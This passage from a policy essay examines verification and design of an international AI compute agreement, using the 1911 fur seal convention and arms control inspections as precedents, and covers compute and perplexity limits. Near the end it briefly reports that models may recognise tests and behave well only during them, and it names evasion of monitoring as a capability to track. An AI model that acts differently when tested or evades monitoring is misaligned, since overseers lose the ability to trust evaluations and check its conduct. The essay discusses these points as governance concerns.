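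No chip design would be completely secure against a government that owned the chips and had a good laboratory. Ansari argues that complete security isn't necessary. Opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical, so the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. A more serious danger is that a government could secretly alter the design at the factory and compromise every chip made there.

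Some engineers have also proposed chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing their license. Such chips would help enforce an agreement as well as check compliance, but many governments would refuse to buy chips that a rival could switch off. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown might reassure them, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

### What past inspections suggest

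In June 2026, researchers associated with Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre published *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a short study of how earlier treaties handled inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 to compare treaties in which governments inspect each other with treaties that use an international organization's inspectors.

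Countries in two-country treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived next to a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Countries in treaties with more members used an organization's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-country treaties.

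Organizations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and tamper-evident seals, eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other. But all ten clauses that protected spying by satellite and similar means, and all seven bans on hiding things from such spying, were in two-country treaties.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new international organization for AI. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

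Their numbers show which kinds of checks governments agreed to, not how well those checks caught cheating. Inspections by an organization may be common in large treaties because they are effective, or because they were the only kind that dozens of governments would accept. Treaties with several members used other kinds of checks more than half the time. The research also covers only 33 treaties and began at a two-day event.

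Still, it suggests that the way an AI agreement is checked might need to change as more countries joined. The United States and China could start by inspecting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. If thirty countries joined, inspections by a single organization would be more practical than having each country inspect the other twenty-nine.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Some treaties let a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site, but governments tend not to do so when the suspect has a powerful ally. The 1911 Convention also had this problem.

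They also warn that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to match the lower end of the engineers' range, since a hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. It would be harder to keep inspectors independent if they hoped to work for the companies they inspected.

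### Could each country try its own offenders?

Under the 1911 rules, any member could stop a suspected sealing ship, but only the ship's own government could put the crew on trial. This could work because the offenders were private businesses. A Japanese captain who hunted seals was breaking Japanese law, and his government would lose little by punishing him.

The same rule might work for a smuggler who sold unregistered chips, or a company that exceeded the limit without its government's knowledge. Detaining a schooner ended its hunt immediately, but a company could finish training a model long before a court reached a verdict, so other countries would need the training to stop while the case went ahead. Each government could promise to shut down a suspected training run within a day or two and let foreign inspectors confirm that it had stopped. The agreement could also require governments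 to report the penalty to the other members, as the 1957 fur seal treaty did.

National trials would be useless if the government itself was cheating, and Scher and Thiergart treat governments as the main threat. No country is likely to convict the people running its own secret military project. The accuser might also have learned about the project from a spy and be unwilling to reveal the evidence in court.

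Other members would then need penalties that didn't depend on a conviction, such as stopping chip deliveries. The Convention's import ban was a penalty of this kind, since it kept out unmarked skins whether or not anyone had been tried.

A government might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a violation in itself and as a sign that the country is hiding something worse, as happens in nuclear inspections. The other members could then act without proving what was in the building.

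### How a compute limit ages

Suppose that inspectors could measure every training run perfectly. A limit on operations would still weaken as algorithms improved.

If the computing needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C / r^t* after *t* years. Anson Ho and colleagues put *r* at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Scher and colleagues used an earlier estimate of three. For an ability that takes 10^26 operations at the start, the two rates give:

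| Years later | Falling sixfold a year | Falling threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The falling amount of computation needed to train a given model would soon undermine the limits that Scher and colleagues suggest. If that amount falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in about two and a half years, and nobody would need permission to train it. If it falls threefold a year, this would take a little over four years. Either way, it would happen before meters built into chips were in wide use, if the estimate of five and a half to eight years is right.

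The research ban in their draft is meant to prevent this. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only familiar methods. But a new algorithm can start as a few lines of code, which are much easier to hide than a data center.

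Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A limit that governments reviewed once a year could become badly outdated between reviews.

Developers could also get around the limit without a breakthrough. Ansari describes several ways to do it:

- Train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation.
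- Improve an existing model with further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computing.
- Enlarge a model after its first round of training.
- Let a finished model spend more computing on each answer.

Some of the most capable models may already fall below well-known compute thresholds. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10^26 would have allowed all of those models.

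The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which models need extra safety measures. Some researchers want to raise it to 10^26 because the largest training runs have grown. That makes sense if the aim is to single out the few biggest models. But regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep the same abilities under control.

### Limiting perplexity instead

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a text-prediction score that takes better algorithms into account. Altman and Brockman also suggest this measure.

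Language models read text in pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average error, or *loss*, over *N* tokens is:

*L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p*

Perplexity is *e^L*, where *L* is the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

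Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that companies agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

A limit on perplexity has an important advantage over a limit on operations because it accounts for better pretraining methods. If researchers find a method that lowers the loss faster, models reach the limit with less computing.

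The rate at which loss falls can also change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's results for 13 models, which the company tested on some of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Crossing Pachocki's range, from 0.7 to 0.68, would take about eleven months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. An agreement would need very precise measurements, because an error of 0.02 could let a company get weeks ahead.

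### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own results and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

His main objection is that perplexity doesn't reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, he compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal score for overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

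OpenAI's own results support this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, such a limit could at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half. It might do less, because companies would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover.

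Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give any real text containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

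His last concern is that companies would shift their efforts to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice tasks for this kind of training and has found evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because their models can split the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models each give a certain word a one-in-four chance. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, so its perplexity is 2. The second looks much better, although the two predictions are equally good. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's for this reason. Measuring the loss per letter instead of per token would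 mostly fix this. Larsen and colleagues think an independent group could easily prepare a shared test.

Kaplan's objections show that perplexity is a poor limit by itself, but they don't show that it is useless. Larsen and colleagues accept much of the criticism and still think the proposal would do more good than harm. Kaplan would track loss along with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

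Governments could also limit how companies use their computers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies report what share of their computing goes to making models more capable, and let independent auditors check. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year. Auditors could check the share without measuring a model's ability, but they would have to decide which research counted toward it, and an experiment on how models learn might serve both safety and capability.

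### Who could change the limits?

All four governments had to agree to any change to the 1911 Convention, so the United States could leave Japan's complaints unanswered for years. Meanwhile, the existing rules stayed in force and protected the seals as well as they had before.

An AI limit would weaken while governments argued, so a government that wanted looser rules could get them by doing nothing. At the sixfold rate, the computing needed for a given ability falls by about 36% in 90 days, the time members of the later fur seal treaty could wait for a meeting after 1976.

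Scher and colleagues would give control to a council that started with the United States and China, because a small group can act faster. But if both had to agree, either could still block a change.

One solution is to make the limit fall automatically unless the members agree to keep it where it is. The schedule could be wrong. American officials kept assuming that the seal herd was growing 8% annually long after its growth had slowed. If an AI agreement cut its limit threefold each year when it should have cut it sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. Technical experts could correct small errors every few months and leave larger changes to the governments.

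Tightening the rules automatically would give more power to the government that wanted them stricter. The other might then feel trapped and leave, as Japan did. A right to call a meeting within days would help, especially if a sudden jump in a model's abilities could trigger one automatically.

### Who would settle the facts?

Japan and the United States disagreed for years about where the Pribilof seals went and what they ate, and never completed a joint study. The United States and China could similarly disagree about how fast algorithms are improving or whether a new safety method works.

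An AI agreement could avoid some of this by setting up a joint scientific group before any dispute began. The group could give every model near the limit the same secret test, with experts from both countries present. Pachocki's proposal includes no such group, and Larsen and colleagues support it provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

The scientists' job would be harder than counting seal pups, which behaved the same whether or not anyone was counting them. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when someone is testing them, so a model might behave well only during the test.

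Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might prove a model stayed below a limit without showing that the limit made anyone safer. Even with accurate measurements, governments would have to decide how much danger to accept.

### How much notice should a country give?

Japan had to give a year's notice before leaving the Convention. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty need to give only three months' notice, but they must explain why they are leaving.

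For AI, what a country could do during the notice period would matter more than how long the period was. A government might spend the year collecting chips and preparing software, then start training as soon as the agreement ended. A site like the Inner Mongolia data center could pass the proposed limit within hours. A notice period would protect the other members only if inspectors stayed and the chips remained in monitored sites until the last day.

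Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with existing chips could break out of an agreement quickly. Destroying the chips and dismantling the factories might delay a breakout by a decade or more, but people would lose the use of the AI they already have.

Leaving could also become more tempting with time. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies keep improving their algorithms while a limit stops them from using the results, a country that leaves could catch up very quickly. After three years at the sixfold rate, a given number of chips could do work that once took 216 times as many. Members of the fur seal convention faced a similar temptation as the herd grew, and it was near its largest when Japan gave notice.

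The agreement would also need to say what happens to the other parties when one leaves. Under the 1911 Convention, notice from one government ended the treaty for all four. That rule would be a mistake for an AI agreement if a small country left, because the others could continue without it and cut off its supply of chips. But if the United States or China gave notice, the other would probably insist on being free to leave on the same day.
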